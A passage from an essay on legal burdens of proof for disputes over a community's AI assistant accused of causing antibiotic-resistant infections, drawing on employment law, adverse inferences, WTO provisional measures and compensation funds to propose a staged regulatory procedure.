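Recent AI laws mostly require companies to keep and disclose records, but not to prove their systems harmless. A rule for disputes over a community's AI could divide the burden similarly. Courts, treaties and compensation schemes already divide it in several ways, which a legislature could combine.

### Producing evidence without having to persuade

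In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court shifted only the burden of producing evidence to the employer. Burdine worked for a job-training division of a Texas agency and applied for her former supervisor's post. The agency left the post vacant for six months, then gave it to a man from another division. It also dismissed Burdine and kept a man as the division's only professional employee, though it soon rehired her elsewhere in the agency. She sued for sex discrimination.

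Under the Court's rules for such a case, the employee must first show that she was qualified for an available job and that the employer rejected her in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The Court called this burden "not onerous". The judge then presumes discrimination until the employer produces evidence of a lawful reason for rejecting her. The reason must be specific enough for her to challenge, and a lawyer's bare assertion doesn't count as evidence, but the employer doesn't have to prove that the reason is true. Once the employer produces this evidence, the presumption disappears and the employee must persuade the judge that the employer discriminated against her.

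The appeals court had required employers to prove their reasons because it feared that employers would otherwise invent them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It thought employers would normally try to back up their reasons anyway, and noted that the employee could demand documents and see the government's file on her complaint.

The antibiotics dispute differs from a dismissal case because an employer knows why it dismissed someone, while the community may not know whether its assistant makes outsiders ill. If the community only had to give an explanation, it could suggest that careless doctors were to blame. Requiring it to open the logs would be more useful and would give the outsiders the kind of access that the Court relied on in *Burdine*.

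### When one side withholds its records

A court can also treat a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would hurt its case, which is called drawing an *adverse inference*. The International Bar Association's arbitration rules, as quoted by Mondaq, allow this when a party withholds a document "without satisfactory explanation".

Control of the evidence can matter even if nobody has refused a request for it. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain blamed Albania for mines that had damaged its warships in Albanian waters. Albania controlled the area, so Britain could hardly get direct proof of what Albania had known, and the International Court of Justice let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. The Court has not been consistent. In a 2007 genocide case, it drew no inference against Serbia, even though Serbia had withheld parts of its defence council's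 records.

An adverse inference adds to the evidence but doesn't shift the burden of proof. How much it adds depends on why an innocent party might refuse to disclose. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance of harm, and the community refuses to open its logs. If she thinks 60% of communities with harmful assistants would refuse, but only 20% of those with harmless ones, the refusal raises her estimate to 67%. If half of the communities with harmless assistants would refuse to protect their members' privacy, her estimate rises only to 44%. A refusal is therefore much stronger evidence when the community can disclose its logs safely.

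Tribunals also examine a party's reason for withholding evidence. In *Metal-Tech v. Uzbekistan* (2013), the claimant withheld testimony because it said witnesses would be in danger for testifying against Uzbekistan. According to the Russian Arbitration Association's *The institute for making an adverse inference*, the tribunal rejected this reason because none of the witnesses lived there.

A rule against withholding logs doesn't help if the community never kept any, and the EU's disclosure rules have the same gap. To close it, a legislature would have to require the community to keep logs, at least from the day it learns of a complaint. The same rule should apply to the hospitals' infection counts.

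### More proof for harsher orders

The outsiders could be required to present only a preponderance of the evidence to get a warning label, but clear and convincing evidence to get a shutdown. The label would appear whenever the assistant recommended antibiotics, and would mention resistance and suggest a laboratory test.

These standards are stricter than the thresholds from the earlier cost formula, which were 10% for suggesting a test and 50% for a shutdown. The extra margin protects the community from a regulator who dislikes it and overestimates the danger. But it also hurts the outsiders. At a 30% probability of harm, the regulator could not order the label permanently, even though on the earlier figures it would bring an expected net benefit of $120,000 a year.

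The difference between the two standards matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose again that the regulator initially thinks 80 and 96 expected infections a year are equally likely. After one year, a count of 88 would justify the label and a count of 94 would justify a shutdown, and about one count in six would justify the label but not a shutdown. After three years, the thresholds would be 264 and 270, and only about one count in twenty would fall between them. Paying for better evidence may therefore be more useful than arguing about the standard.

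### Orders that lapse

A regulator who cannot justify a permanent order may still have good reason to impose a temporary one. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety and on animal and plant health, reprinted in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents* (2018), a country may not maintain a restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence". If the evidence is insufficient, the country may adopt a provisional restriction based on "available pertinent information", but it must seek better information and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

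Japan failed to meet these conditions in a 1999 WTO Appellate Body case. To keep out the codling moth, Japan required exporters to test their quarantine treatment separately on each variety of apple, cherry and several other products. The Appellate Body held that even if this was a provisional measure, Japan had not looked for the right information. Its data did not address whether the treatment worked differently on different varieties, which was what the parties disputed. Japan had also waited too long to review the rule, since the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect.

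Lang (2008) notes that it is not entirely clear what happens if a government neglects this research or review. A fixed expiry date would settle this, because the order would end unless someone justified renewing it.

A temporary order can also make harm harder to detect. Suppose the assistant causes 16 infections a year and the label prevents ten of them. Over three years, the hospitals would expect 258 infections with the label, instead of 288 without it. The count would reach 264 only a little over a third of the time, and the regulator would probably conclude that the assistant was harmless. Leaving the label off would give a clearer answer but allow 30 more people to fall ill.

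The regulator could compromise by showing the label to a random half of the members. That would prevent about 15 of the 30 infections and let researchers compare how many antibiotics the two halves took. They could not tell from this alone how many outsiders had fallen ill as a result, but they would learn whether the label changed what members did.

### Paying for harm without naming the victims

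None of these rules helps the infected patient who has a one-in-six chance of being a victim. A compensation fund can help, because it replaces proof in each case with a general rule about who qualifies.

The United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries since the 1980s. A tax of $0.75 on each dose pays for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they appear. A patient whose injury matches the table does not have to provide other proof that the vaccine caused it. Other patients can still try to prove causation. The fund also protects manufacturers, since patients generally have to apply to it before suing. Congress feared that lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages, much as a community might fear losing its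 AI to lawsuits.

Japan applied the idea to air pollution in a 1973 law. Patients qualified for compensation if they had spent long enough in a designated area and had a listed disease, such as chronic bronchitis or asthma. Matsuno and Ueta explain in *A Socio-Economic Evaluation of the SOx-charge in Japan* that 80% of the money came from charges on sulphur oxide emissions at 8,000 to 9,000 installations and the rest from motor vehicle taxes. *The 1973 Japanese Law for the Compensation of Pollution-Related Health Damage* (2011) adds that a council of medical, legal and other experts examined the patients.

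Under the Japanese scheme, the charges on polluters only roughly matched the harm they caused. Matsuno and Ueta point out that current emitters paid for illnesses that earlier emissions had partly caused, and that factories paid nothing for nitrogen oxides. The government stopped certifying new air pollution victims in 1988. *Reevaluating Role of Tort Liability System in Japan* (2020) argues that the scheme does not work well for pollution and that lawsuits have had to make up for its limits.

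A British scheme for radiation workers, which nuclear employers and trade unions set up in 1982, uses each worker's radiation dose to estimate the probability that the work caused the cancer. Prospect's *The Compensation Scheme for Radiation Linked Diseases (CSRLD)* (2026) says that the scheme pays if this probability is at least 20%, and usually pays more as it rises. The infected outsider, at about 17%, would not quite qualify. An American programme for nuclear workers requires 50%, according to the CDC, the U.S. public health agency. But its rules, which J. J. Keller (2025) reproduces, use the upper end of a 99% confidence range for the probability, so uncertainty counts in the worker's favour.

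A fund for the outsiders would do better without a minimum. A committee of the U.S. National Academies described payments weighted by the probability of causation as an attractive alternative. Suppose an independent study shows a 65% chance that the assistant causes 16 infections a year, each costing $60,000. The fund could charge the community 65% of the $960,000 total, or $624,000, and pay each of the 96 patients $6,500.

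That charge comes to $15.60 a member, more than the $12 a year that the assistant is worth to each member. If the community adopted the label, only six infections would remain, and the charge would fall to $5.85 a member. The inconvenience of the label adds $1.50, for a total of $7.35, so members would be better off keeping the assistant with the label than losing it. The charge would therefore push the community towards the milder remedy without an order. But it would not make a patient well again, and no sum could restore the last-resort drug.

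### Lighter burdens for communities that share data

Under WTO rules, a country's health measures are presumed lawful if they follow international standards. A country with different methods can still have them accepted if it objectively demonstrates that they give the same protection and allows inspection. A regulator could likewise make inspection a condition of the presumption of care that the International Court's climate opinion suggested for communities in a common scheme. These communities would have to admit inspectors as well as publish their figures, and outsiders could still rebut the presumption with evidence.

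Sharing data would also make small effects easier to detect, because researchers could combine figures from many communities. But the shared standard could be used to impose the majority's values. If it required every assistant to follow ordinary medical advice, the self-treatment community could join only by giving up the belief its assistant exists to serve. The standard should therefore limit the effects on outsiders and leave the method to each community. Small communities might also need extra time and technical help, which WTO rules encourage for developing countries.

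### The devices as one procedure

The following illustrative procedure combines these devices but does not describe existing law. The outsiders keep the burden of persuasion throughout.

| Stage | What each side must do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Outsiders show a plausible mechanism and an early signal from this community | The community must answer |
| Disclosure | The community gives an independent expert its logs without names | An unexplained refusal counts against it |
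| Study | Both sides give the researchers access for three years | The regulator may order a temporary label, which lapses when the study ends |
| Ruling | Outsiders prove harm by a preponderance for a lasting label, or by clear and convincing evidence for a shutdown | If they fail, the restrictions end |
| Reopening | Either side brings important new evidence | The regulator reconsiders the ruling |

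The regulator would choose the researchers after consulting both sides, as WTO panels choose their experts. A public fund would pay for the study. The study should rely on new hospital counts because the outsiders complained after an unusually bad year, and a year picked because it was bad will tend to exaggerate the danger.

The claim of probabilistic harm goes through the procedure fairly smoothly. The rise from 80 to 96 is an early signal, and doctors understand the mechanism. The expert finds that the assistant recommends antibiotics much more often than an ordinary chatbot. Half the members see a temporary label, and after three years the researchers put the probability of 16 extra infections a year at 65%. The regulator makes the label permanent and extends it to everyone but does not shut the assistant down, and the fund pays the patients.

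The result of a cumulative harm claim depends on whom the regulator examines. In the earlier case of twenty communities that each add 1.6 infections a year, no study of a single community could detect the increase. The regulator would have to hear all twenty cases together and divide a charge among the communities according to how many antibiotics their assistants recommended. At $60,000 an infection, the 32 infections would bring a total charge of $1.92 million, or $96,000 for each community if split equally. Careless doctors would pay none of it unless the legislature included them.

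The claim about the last-resort drug depends on what the outsiders have to prove. They lose if they must prove that the drug will fail and injure people, because the five-step chain gave only a 33% probability, but a well-supported 33% could be enough if they must prove only that the assistant creates a serious risk of this. A legislature should choose the second standard where nobody can undo the damage. The regulator could then forbid the assistant to recommend that drug without a doctor's approval, first temporarily and later permanently if samples from members showed growing resistance. Without such samples, the temporary order would lapse even though the danger might be real.

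### Where the procedure could fail

Opponents could use disclosure to harass a community or expose its members. Removing names is not enough to protect people in a group of 400, because one question about a rare disease may identify the person who asked it. The expert could instead read the logs on the community's own computers and release only totals, and the regulator could penalise anyone who leaked more. This is reasonable where officials are honest, but it fails where the state itself is hostile, as Russia was to the Jehovah's Witnesses, because the "independent" expert might pass everything to the police. Such a community would have a satisfactory explanation for refusing, and an adverse inference against it would be unjust.

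A low threshold for complaints may also invite one claim after another. Petitions to the American vaccine programme rose 62%, from 803 in 2015 to 1,301 in 2025, and more than 3,400 were waiting by the end of that period. The law allows only eight officials to decide them. These figures do not show that the petitions were weak, and the programme had added a common shoulder injury to its table in 2017. Joint hearings would help here too, and related claims could share one release of logs. A stream of unrelated claims could still exhaust a small group, even if a public fund paid the direct costs.

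Temporary orders tend to last, because an official who lets one lapse will take the blame if somebody then falls ill. The expiry date helps, and so would a rule that any renewal needs a preponderance of the evidence. But if the community delays the study, or the researchers learn too little in three years, a strict expiry date ends protection before anyone knows whether it is still needed. The regulator could extend the order by the length of any delay the community caused. If nobody is to blame for the lack of evidence, one side has to bear the risk, and this procedure puts it on the outsiders.

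A catastrophe may leave no time for any of these stages. If a community's AI were helping someone make a dangerous pathogen, a three-year study would be far too slow. The regulator would need power to stop the system at once on limited evidence, with a court reviewing the order within days. This works only if there is a warning. If the first sign of harm would be the disaster itself, any complaint would come too late, and the law would have to require proof of safety before launch for that narrow class of systems.

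Finally, somebody has to decide whether the outsiders' mechanism is plausible, which can give an official a lot of power. In the vaccine programme, the U.S. health secretary can change the table of injuries by regulation. One secretary added the shoulder injury, a rule published in January 2021 removed it, and the government later withdrew that rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that some news reports have speculated that the secretary may try to add autism. People can challenge such changes in court.

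A mixed panel that gave written reasons and whose decisions could be appealed would be less exposed to politics than a single official. Still, its medical members would probably share the mainstream view of antibiotics that the self-treatment community rejects. Letting the community appoint some members would help with bias, but the procedure would have no adequate way to settle what counts as good evidence if the two sides disagree about medicine itself.
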